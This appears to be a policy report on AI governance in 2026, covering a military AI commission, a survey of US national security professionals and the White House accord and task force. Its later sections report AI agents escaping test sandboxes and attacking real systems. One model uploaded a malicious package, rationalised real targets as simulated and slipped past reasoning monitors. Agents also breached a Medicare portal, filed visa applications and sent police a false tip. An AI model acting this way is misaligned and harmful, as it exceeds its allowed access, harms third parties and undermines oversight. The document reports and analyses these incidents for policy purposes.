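The Dutch government launched the Global Commission in February 2023 at a summit on responsible military AI, which it hosted with South Korea in The Hague. The commission's chairman is Yun Byung-se, a former South Korean foreign minister, and its other members include former officials, lawyers and academics from several regions. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a think tank, runs the commission's secretariat. The members speak for themselves, so they can agree on a text that their governments would reject.

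The commission published its report, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025. Its central recommendation is that armed forces build legal and ethical requirements into an AI system from the start and keep applying them through testing, use and retirement. The commission wants people to remain responsible for decisions on the use of force and to keep control of nuclear weapons. It also wants governments to keep discussing military AI with each other, companies and researchers.

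This approach suits a missile, because the buyer can write the specification. It is harder to apply to an advanced general-purpose model, which a company has usually designed and trained for millions of other customers before a defence ministry considers it. The British peers raised a similar problem in 2023, when they wrote that outside suppliers might not let the ministry inspect a model's training data and processes. A ministry can still decide what to connect the model to and how closely to monitor it, but by then it is too late to influence the training.

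For a general-purpose model, "by design" would have to mean something like a condition of purchase. A ministry could refuse any model whose developer won't show how it trained the model and what it found when it looked for deception. Several ministries acting together would have more influence than one, which is a good reason to pursue the idea through an international commission.

The commission's concern with human control also differs from concern about misalignment. The commission asks whether a person makes, or can answer for, a decision to use force. A commander could meet that standard while relying on a model that conceals information from its users.

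Government support for the wider effort has been modest. When the summit met again in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed its declaration, and the United States and China did not sign. The commission can do little to change this because it has no legislature to lobby or annual defence bill to amend.

### The bodies compared

| Body | Loss of control or misalignment | Safety and security | Main recommendation |
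|---|---|---|---|
| Lords weapons committee, 2023 | Human control of weapons; none of its four main proposals concerns misaligned goals | Treats accidents and attacks together | Define autonomous weapons; ban AI from nuclear command |
| Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, 2026 | Not in its chapter on sovereign capabilities; secrecy hides ministers' own discussions | Mostly security, including dependence on allies | Define sovereign capabilities and rank them |
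| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026 | Names loss of control | Names both; separate remedies for developers and criminals | Close ten gaps in the law; seek a convention |
| China's National Security Commission, 2023 | Neither in the public summary; proceedings are secret | One word for both; the context favours security | Improve the governance of data and AI |
| China's governance framework, 2024 and 2025 | Both versions, including self-copying and power-seeking | One word for both; mixes the two | Keep AI under human control; voluntary |
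| Global Commission on military AI, 2025 | Mainly human control over the use of force | Covers both through the life of a military system | Build responsibility in from the design stage |

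## September 2026: what national security professionals say they fear

On September 2, 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, published a survey of 111 people who work in or around US national security. Their answers were anonymous, whereas commissions and committees publish what their members are willing to sign. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, helped with the survey, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) funded it.

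### Who answered

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) report in *AI and the Future of National Security* that they sent 350 invitations through their professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and offered $150 for a completed questionnaire. They collected answers between April 30 and July 15, mostly online but with 16 in interviews. About 87% of the respondents had worked for the US government, typically for ten years, and they included retired generals and former under secretaries.

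These people are experienced, but they aren't typical of national security staff. More than 93% had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% worked on AI's risks or opportunities as part of their job. Staff who rarely think about AI were unlikely to be invited. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider AI an important policy issue.

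This kind of selection can matter a lot. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard whose median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment was about 50%. AI researchers who answered nearly the same question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The groups differed in other ways too, and IST invited its respondents rather than surveying a self-selected audience, so its bias is probably much smaller, though nobody knows how large it is.

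### What they fear and expect

When asked to rank the top three threats from AI to US national security, 72% of respondents included misuse by adversaries, for example to make biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation came next at 51%. Weaknesses in the cybersecurity of AI systems and people gradually ceding agency to AI tied at 39%.

IST defined AGI as AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. The median best guess for its arrival was 2032, and the median respondent was 90% confident that it would arrive by 2040. The median date for superintelligence was 2038, although twenty respondents thought AGI would never lead to it.

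Respondents also estimated the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. IST's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), misreports this as 33% of respondents expecting it to happen. Mauro (2026) reports in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* that Tkeshelashvili, speaking at the launch event, called respondents "very confident" that AI would escape human control within ten years, though the median respondent thought it probably wouldn't.

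It also isn't clear how severe a loss of control respondents had in mind. The press release describes AI beyond human control "with no way to regain it", while the full report leaves out that condition and doesn't reprint the questionnaire. An agent that escaped human control only temporarily would fit the report's description but not the press release's.

Forty percent of respondents saw at least a 5% chance that AI would kill 10 million people or more by 2050, and 26% saw at least a 10% chance. Most put the chance of human extinction below 1%. These numbers are not very precise. Seventeen respondents gave contradictory timeline forecasts, for example by choosing a later year for a 10% chance of an event than for a 50% chance.

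### How much risk is acceptable

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues then asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. About 35% set the limit below 1%, while 12% set it at 20% or higher. Another 24% were too uncertain to choose a limit. NSCAI had left each agency to decide how much confidence in a system was enough, and these answers suggest that officials could reach very different decisions.

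The survey's best-known result compares each person's limit with their own estimate of the risk. Only 56 people gave usable answers to both questions. The headcounts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Estimated risk compared with the acceptable limit | Share of the 56 | People |
|---|---|---|
| In a higher range | 45% | 25 |
| In the same range | 16% | 9 |
| In a lower range | 39% | 22 |

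The first two rows add up to the 61% in the press release, which is 34 people, or 31% of everyone who took the survey. The nine people in the middle row may not think the risk is too high, because someone who estimated it at 2% and would accept 4% could have chosen the same range for both. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues overstate the result when they write that "most" respondents believe the risk already exceeds their limit, since only 45% of the 56 clearly believe this.

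Even so, 25 people from this field thought the danger was greater than society should accept for the sake of AI leadership. The USCC did not weigh that danger when it proposed a race to AGI in 2024. Only 10% of respondents would prioritize developing AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous.

### The cyber, nuclear and biological panels

People with the relevant expertise could also answer questions about particular fields. The last column shows what the 95% margin of error would be for a result near 50% if the panel had been a random sample, which it wasn't.

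| Panel | Size | Results about enemies | Results about accidents or lost control | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 42 | 57% expect AI to favour attackers | 28% are somewhat confident, and nobody highly confident, that operators could regain control of an AI system that exceeded its limits | ±15 points |
| Nuclear weapons | 42 | 72% are at least moderately concerned about an arms race over AI in nuclear command | 62% put mistaken AI advice among the top three risks; 62% put overreliance on AI under time pressure there | ±15 points |
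| Chemical and biological weapons | 25 | 52% think AI favours attackers; 12% think it favours defenders | None reported | ±20 points |

In the smallest panel, the 52% majority was 13 people, so it would have disappeared if one of them had answered differently. The 12% who thought AI favours defenders were three people. The panel was more worried about biology than chemistry, and 70% thought AI already increased the risk of biological weapons or would do so within about three years.

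The nuclear panel mostly feared accidents. Its members described a crisis in which a false warning, or one that an AI system misread, rushed leaders into a launch. In the full survey, 96% agreed with NSCAI's rule that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

### Why misuse ranks first when loss of control seems likely

Respondents can consistently give loss of control a one-in-three chance and rank misuse as the main threat if they think misuse is nearly certain or will do damage sooner. They could also put both in their top three. Since 72% chose misuse and 39% chose ceding agency, at least 11% must have done so. IST has each person's answers, so it could count the actual overlap and check whether the people who expect AGI soonest worry more about ceding agency.

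Another possibility is that respondents think most losses of control would be survivable. If *L* is a loss of control within ten years and *C* is an AI catastrophe by 2050, then

P(*C* given *L*) ≤ P(*C*) / P(*L*)

Someone who put *L* at 33% and *C* at 3% would have to believe that at most 9% of such losses lead to a catastrophe. IST could calculate this limit for each respondent. A low limit would make sense if respondents were imagining agents that escape for a few days, but would be surprising if they were imagining a permanent loss of control.

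The answer options may also have affected the results. Among the leading answers, the closest to loss of control was a gradual ceding of agency, which doesn't describe an AI agent breaking out of a test. Respondents ranked safety problems higher when the options were more specific. When asked about military AI, 62% put decisions moving too fast for human command in their top three, which ranked above the danger that adversaries' AI would erode American superiority.

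*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, also suggests that the form of a question matters. Respondents answered "What worries you most about AI?" in their own words. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the answers suggested that researchers were not concerned about existential risk. Yet AI researchers in the 2023 survey gave extinction or disempowerment a median probability of 5% when asked for a number. IST can't test this explanation with its existing data, because everyone saw the same options in the same order. It would need to give different versions of the question to randomly chosen groups.

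Finally, people who have spent their careers studying enemies may think of them first. IST could test this by comparing its defence specialists with its technology specialists, though many people belong to both groups. The nuclear panel's answers count against this explanation, since few fields have a longer history of preparing for deliberate attack. The wording of the options explains the pattern better, so the 72% is weak evidence that officials consider security more important than safety.

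### How other forecasters compare

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that their respondents' timelines are close to those of professional forecasters. That is true of some forecasters. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033.

The Forecasting Research Institute, IST's partner, got much later dates from its panel of AI experts in April and May. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happened, the median date was 2050. These figures imply a roughly 40% chance by 2050.

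The panel set a stricter test for AGI. A commercial system would have to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Different definitions can easily account for a gap this large. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that researchers' median dates differed by more than 69 years depending on whether they were asked about "full automation of labor" or about machines doing most jobs as well as a typical person.

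The expert panel's forecasts may also be too slow. Its median member expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. The testing organisation METR measured 3.1 hours on May 8, before the panel had finished answering. In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027. The security professionals' earlier dates therefore look at least as reasonable as the panel's.

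Forecasts of catastrophe are even harder to compare, because each survey defines "catastrophe" differently. The table adds the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from May and June 2026, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025.

| Who answered | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
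|---|---|---|---|
| IST's respondents | AI kills at least 10 million people | 2050 | 40% of them gave at least 5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI causes the death of over 10% of humanity within five years | 2050 | Median 1% if AI progress is slow, 5% if it is rapid |
| The same experts | AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | Median 62% |
| Saeri and colleagues' experts | AI's dangerous capabilities cause over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | 2030 | Mean 21.5% |

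A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, 80 times IST's threshold. A person's estimate for the smaller catastrophe should be at least as high as for the larger one, yet fewer than half of IST's respondents gave the smaller one a 5% chance. They also expected fast progress, so the 5% forecast is the fairer comparison. By this measure, the security professionals were no more alarmed than the AI experts, and perhaps a little less so.

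Saeri and colleagues report a much higher number for a much shorter period, but a financial loss alone could count as a catastrophe in their study. Their figure is also a mean, which a few very high answers can raise. Their category of dangerous capabilities covers misuse, misalignment and accidents, so its high score doesn't show which of these worried the experts most. None of the forecasts in the table is specifically about losing control, so IST's 33% has no close comparison.

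IST's respondents also doubted that institutions were ready. Speed of response was the gap in defences against AI threats that they chose most often (59%). Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Most Think Governance Is Failing* found similar pessimism among foreign policy experts, who disagreed about almost everything else.

### The funder and the timing

FLI is not a neutral funder, since it hosts a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. When the two organisations announced the project, its agenda already included loss of control and policymakers' appetite for risk, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025).

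IST's policy is that its supporters do not determine its conclusions, and some of the results do not help a campaigner's case. Of six ways to reduce catastrophic risk, respondents had the least confidence in international coordination. Between speed and safety, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. The report's foreword describes this as "tilted toward caution", although the difference is about three respondents.

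FLI's priorities probably influenced the choice of questions more than the answers. A funder with other interests might have asked how much risk the country should accept from falling behind China. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* made a related complaint about the framing of an earlier survey of AI researchers.

The survey opened just after Anthropic announced its Mythos model and closed days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. Tkeshelashvili was sure that the summer's incidents would have influenced the results. They probably would have raised the estimates for loss of control. But they might not have changed the ranking of threats, because a security official could also see the break-in as showing what an enemy could do with the same model. IST could find out by repeating the survey with the same people.

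## Autumn 2026: the White House task force and the call for a new commission

The incidents of summer 2026 came too late to affect the survey's results, but they changed the White House's approach. The Trump administration had relied on voluntary commitments from AI companies, but by October 9 it was telling them they had to report incidents and had put the country's most senior intelligence official in charge of deciding what to do next.

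### Agents that attacked real systems

By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June, by Fortune's count (*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...*, October 2026). In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, November 2026).

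Anthropic published a detailed account of how four of its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. Each model had to attack a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Each was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The models also lacked the released versions' safeguards against cyberattacks.

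In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most software written in Python. It needed an email address to register and a phone number to get the email address, so it looked for cryptocurrency to buy a number. When that failed, it found a free disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

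Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing in their reasoning that the internet they saw was a simulation. Its researchers later tested this explanation by restarting Mythos 5 from various points in the record and editing the evidence to make a simulation less plausible. The model acknowledged more often that it might do real harm, but stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies shown the same evidence without the history were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The researchers concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue the task.

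An investigator who accepted the first explanation would have closed the internet connection and left the model alone. In a simulated version of a similar test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic had not found a problem this serious in its checks before release.

The company was investigating itself, though it also gave METR access to its records and staff for an independent inquiry. The company found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they had done. On this evidence, the models were pursuing an assigned goal by unacceptable means. That is less alarming than an agent pursuing a goal of its own, but it still did damage to strangers.

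### The appeal for a slowdown and the accord

Leaders of the main AI companies were also warning of catastrophic risk and calling for a slowdown and government regulation, according to *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026). Anthropic favoured a "coordinated, verifiable" way to pace development. A company that slows down alone loses its lead, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, and companies that agreed to slow down together would suspect each other of cheating without verification. They would probably also need the government's help, since American competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce.

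Those who sought a slowdown did not get one, but on September 29 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should establish four layers of control. The first is internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and stop the model from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. The second is an internal team that checks that these controls work. The third is an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again, and the fourth is an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

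Several layers are safer than one only if they can fail separately. Suppose the controls, the internal team and the auditor each miss 20% of serious faults (an invented figure). If their misses are independent, a fault gets past all three with a probability of

0.2³ = 0.8%

But if the team and the auditor see only what the controls report, the figure stays at 20%. This is a concern because Anthropic's investigation found that the monitors it tested for reading a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The reasoning led them to classify everything as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen would have caught it. An auditor therefore needs the raw records of what a model did as well as the monitors' reports.

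Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though it allows that laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the companies with "accepting responsibility", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start".

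The accord might have a little more legal force than Trump's phrase suggests. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers, and it has long treated some broken promises about privacy and security as deception. A company that advertised an independent audit and never held one could face such a case. But the FTC would have to show that the promise had misled customers, and most of the accord's promises are so general that a breach would be hard to prove.

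### Who runs the Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the signing, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists its leaders. Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The others are Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC; Scott Kupor, who directs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, who was already a central figure in the response to AI security problems, according to Horizon Launchpad's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*

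None of the four is an AI researcher. Clayton is a lawyer who formerly chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises American financial markets. According to his official biography from ODNI, which he now directs, he also helped lead efforts to protect financial networks from cyberattack. His financial background is relevant because the accord's layers closely resemble the way banks manage risk. However, a bank's auditors can check the books against detailed accounting rules, and nobody has written equivalent rules for a model's alignment.

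Michael's position is more awkward because he negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon and wrote the memorandum that justified designating it a supply chain risk. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Michael will now build the system through which AI companies give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards). Anthropic is still fighting the Pentagon in court, and it will have to report its failures to an official who might use them against it.

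The task force held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted its charter (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). That started a 120-day period, ending on February 12, 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run a working group on the accord. Cairncross was also due to oversee some of the American testing centre's senior staff, which would let him compare the companies' promises with the government's test results.

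Trump said the task force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, critical infrastructure operators and AI companies. Its members did not discuss new laws or rules at the October meeting, according to a White House account cited by Stan.

### Twenty visa applications

The task force's first case came on October 8, a week before its charter, when Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 applications for temporary visas. The model submitted one in May and 19 in August, using the public form on the department's website. The department processed none of them and found no sign of hacking, according to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*.

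The next day, the task force's leaders called this and Anthropic's other cases "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". Fraud normally involves someone who means to deceive, but the public accounts mention no attacker who hijacked the model and no user who wanted a visa. This case was therefore a safety failure by the adversary test.

A false tip to the Philadelphia police suggests how such a failure can happen. On July 18 Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a page about an unsolved murder, the model filled in the tip form and wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. Its instructions banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic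 Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed most of the cases it disclosed that week to "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task and works around a restriction instead of stopping. The murder tip looks different because the model met no obstacle. It did something harmful that nobody had thought to forbid, much like the forgotten objectives that NSCAI warned about in 2020. A longer list of banned actions would help only until the model did something harmful that the list didn't cover.

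The task force's leaders told Anthropic to inform the people affected, repair any damage, cooperate with the police and add safeguards. These steps are similar to what companies usually do after a data breach, and they make sense here too. A safety investigator would also want to know exactly what the visa model's instructions were, whether newer models do the same thing, and how training produced the behaviour. The leaders did not publicly ask for any of this, though their demand for "concrete safeguards" could cover it.

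Anthropic said it was changing its training, and it switched off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. The restriction protects outsiders but makes the tests less realistic, and the company had already found that they were a poor guide to what its models do on the real internet.

### A duty to report, without a penalty

The task force's leaders wrote that reporting and fixing incidents was "not optional" for any AI company. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described this as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies. But the leaders named no penalty and cited no statute that gave them the power to require this. They referred to a memorandum of understanding with the companies, yet none of the accord's four layers, as Mascellino describes them, requires a company to report incidents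 to the government. The guidance on control incidents that NIST, NSA and CISA issued that month treats such reports as voluntary.

The leaders also said that delay "will not be tolerated", but they set no time limit. The authorities had waited months to hear about three of the year's incidents.

| Incident | When it happened | When the authorities learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agent enters the Medicare portal | June | September |
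| Anthropic's model applies for visas | May and August | October 8 |
| Anthropic's model sends a false murder tip | July 18 | October 7 |

Anthropic discovered its cases in late September and reported them within about two weeks, so most of the delay came before anyone at the company knew about them. If a deadline runs from discovery, companies that rarely check their records will have little to report, and the most careful developers will appear to have the most incidents. Checking is also hard. Anthropic's first search for break-ins covered about 141,000 records and overlooked a set that contained a fourth case. It then searched 481 million. Michael's protocol should therefore require companies to search their records on a regular schedule.

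Penalties matter too. Let *D* be the damage a company suffers by disclosing an incident, *q* the probability that somebody else reveals it, and *P* the extra penalty for having hidden it. Hiding the incident costs *q*(*D* + *P*) on average. A company that considers only its own costs will report if this is more than *D*, which means

*P* > *D*(1 − *q*)/*q*

The penalty must be more than 2.3 times the cost of disclosure if *q* is 0.3, but only a quarter of that cost if *q* is 0.8. With no penalty, the company never gains by reporting. Lost trust is also a penalty, though, and some executives will report incidents because they think it is right, so the task force's demand may still have some effect. Michael could also easily raise *q* by asking agencies to look for such activity themselves. The false tip was in the Philadelphia police website's records, marked as spam, for 81 days before Anthropic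 told anyone there.

### The three parts of the risk report

At its first meeting, the task force commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. According to Gold, the report will have three parts: cyberattacks and the protection of critical infrastructure, biological dangers and dual-use technology, and "model control and accountability". Presidents usually fill the council with scientists and executives from outside government, so some members may have a financial interest in AI, as several NSCAI members did.

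The Homeland Security board and Trump's June order on models with advanced cyber abilities already addressed the first area. But earlier officials mostly pictured a criminal or a foreign state attacking a power grid or hospital. The Medicare breach raises the possibility that a company's own agent breaks in without anyone intending an attack. A hospital's network staff would respond to either kind of break-in in much the same way, by fixing the flaw and restricting access, so they need the companies' warnings as much as the White House does. The council could recommend that the reporting system include these staff.

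Dual-use applications, such as a design tool that can help produce either a vaccine or a toxin, have both civilian and military uses. NSCEB and the American testing centre have both worked on this problem. The council may struggle to say how much AI adds to the danger, because methods of measuring it are still unsettled. The testing centre is accepting comments on its draft guidance until February 22, ten days after the task force's deadline.

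"Model control and accountability" is the least familiar of the three, and the phrase could mean several things.

| Meaning of "control" | What the council would study | Who might have to answer for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a model within the limits its operator sets | Training, monitoring, containment and ways to stop a model | The developer, and the operator who gave the model access |
| Deciding who may direct, restrict or switch off a model | Suppliers' limits on military use; the government's right to keep a system running | The supplier and the customer, as their contract provides |
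| Keeping models away from enemies and criminals | Theft of weights, exports and open models | The thief or user, and a developer with weak security |

Only the first meaning covers loss of control as alignment researchers understand it. It is also the most natural reading, because Anthropic's incidents had prompted the task force's first public demand a week earlier. The second is close to the issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which Michael took part. The third fits Trump's June memorandum, which *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (Government Executive, 2026) summarises as an effort to speed up AI adoption and protect models and data centres from foreign adversaries.

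In the first sense, this mandate goes further than earlier ones. NSCAI could choose whether to study misaligned systems, Biden left tests of autonomous behaviour to a small civilian institute, and Trump's June memorandum covered only the government's own systems. In October the task force gave control the same prominence as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and it plans to consult the companies that develop frontier models.

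The council would help most by proposing how much misbehaviour is acceptable. Two of Anthropic's newer models took harmful actions in about 30% of runs of a test designed to tempt them, but that figure means little without knowing how often such temptations occur in real work. Suppose one arises in every million tasks and a company's agents carry out 100 million tasks a day (invented figures). The expected number of harmful actions is then

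100,000,000 × 0.000001 × 0.3 = 30 a day

If such temptations were a thousand times rarer, the same model would cause harm about once a month. The council could ask companies to estimate both numbers and state the total they would tolerate.

The same outside partner built all four of the tests in which Claude models broke into real systems. A developer could blame such a partner for leaving the tests connected to the internet, and the partner could blame the model for using the connection. The developer should be accountable for both, because it chose the partner and supplied a model without its usual safeguards.

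### The case for a congressional commission

On October 23, eight days after the task force adopted its charter, Zoë Baird called for a bipartisan commission like the one Congress created in 2018. Baird, who had advised Biden's commerce secretary on technology, proposed that the commission include the leaders of the relevant congressional committees, former officials, public interest groups, companies and independent experts, and that it answer four questions.

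The first question is what role the federal government should have, what abilities it needs and what it should do in an emergency. The second is what developers and users of AI are responsible for, and how the government should enforce that. The third is how companies, agencies and allies should share information about risks before they cause harm. The last is which international partnerships are most urgent, including agreements with China, which she thinks has its own reasons to fear the loss of human control. In 2024 the USCC proposed racing China to AGI.

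These are largely questions about organisation, which commissions handle well. Baird does not ask how much risk the country should accept, a question on which the security professionals who answered IST's survey disagreed widely. A commission that assigned everyone a duty without setting a standard would repeat NSCAI's omission.

Baird wants a first report within six months, so that the new Congress is ready to legislate by spring. The government commissions she cites as precedents took longer. In 1994, five years after the Berlin Wall fell, Congress created the Aspin-Brown Commission, which reconsidered the purpose of the intelligence agencies and reported in 1996. Congress created the commission on the September 11 attacks more than a year after they happened, and its report took another 20 months. Her faster example was a private task force that the Markle Foundation, which she then led,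 convened in April 2002. Within six months, it had produced a plan for sharing intelligence.

NSCAI's record is also discouraging, since it started work almost seven months after the law that created it. On that schedule, a commission created in January 2027 would start in August and deliver its first report in February 2028. Congress could save time by setting a short deadline for appointments and letting members start before every seat is filled.

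The September 11 commission is a better precedent for what such a body can achieve. It recommended a single head for the intelligence agencies, and in December 2004 Congress created the post that Clayton now holds. But that commission found that agencies had failed to share information they held, whereas much of the evidence about AI incidents is in the records of companies, which may not have read it. The September 11 commission could issue subpoenas, and a commission on AI would need the same power. Without it, METR could examine Anthropic's records only with the company's consent.

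A commission might also give legislators an excuse to postpone harder decisions. Baird tries to prevent this by asking for some measures immediately, including a government safety review and independent reviewers placed inside the companies. Those measures would do more than a commission to reduce risk in the next year. They are also harder to pass, so Congress could create the commission without passing them.

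### Self-regulation and its conditions

The main rival proposal is for the industry to regulate itself. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, the former NSA official who analysed Trump's June memorandum, predicts that Clayton will let the six companies set up a self-regulatory organisation. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers and which Clayton oversaw at the SEC.

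This has advantages. The companies understand their models better than any agency does, and they could agree on a format for incident reports within weeks. The accord already encourages them to meet regularly to set standards.

Nguyen recognises the objection that nobody would trust six companies to define safety and then judge themselves. He would have a national laboratory or similar centre represent national security priorities and a civil society organisation represent the public. Banks, health companies and others that use frontier models would form a separate class of members. Britain's AI Security Institute and other allied bodies would also have a forum. Members whose advice the organisation rejected could say so publicly or complain to an official overseer.

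Even under these conditions, an AI organisation would lack FINRA's powers over a company that stayed out, unless Congress granted them. Most brokers who deal with the public have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and the SEC has to approve its rules. Punishing members would also be harder for an AI organisation. FINRA can expel one of several thousand firms without disrupting the market, whereas an organisation with six core members would hesitate to expel one, especially if the armed forces depended on that company's models.

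The Super Intelligence Force already exists, its leaders run agencies, and it got a response from Anthropic before it had a charter, so some people in Washington may prefer to leave the matter to it. But the president can dismiss its leaders at will, and they don't have to publish what they learn and could lose interest once the incidents leave the news. These proposals are compatible, and the most promising combination is probably an industry body that writes detailed standards under a law that makes membership and incident reports compulsory. A commission that includes legislators would be well suited to drafting that law.

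### What Congress has done so far

The annual defence act created NSCAI, NSCEB and the Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee, so the fiscal 2027 bill is an obvious place for a new commission. Baird, however, names no bill or sponsor for the commission she proposes. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would direct the Pentagon's AI office to set up a team to follow the progress of China and other adversaries towards AGI and produce classified work on it at least once a year. The team would not examine whether American systems were under control.

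Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale (November 2026), in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Committees could put Baird's questions to the companies without waiting for a commission. Congress would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto to create one, and he might see it as a competitor to his own task force.

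The Pentagon's steering committee must report on AGI by January 31, and the task force's deadline is February 12, which was 69 days away on December 5. Legislators would lose little by reading both sets of findings before they settle a commission's mandate, provided that the two bodies share them.
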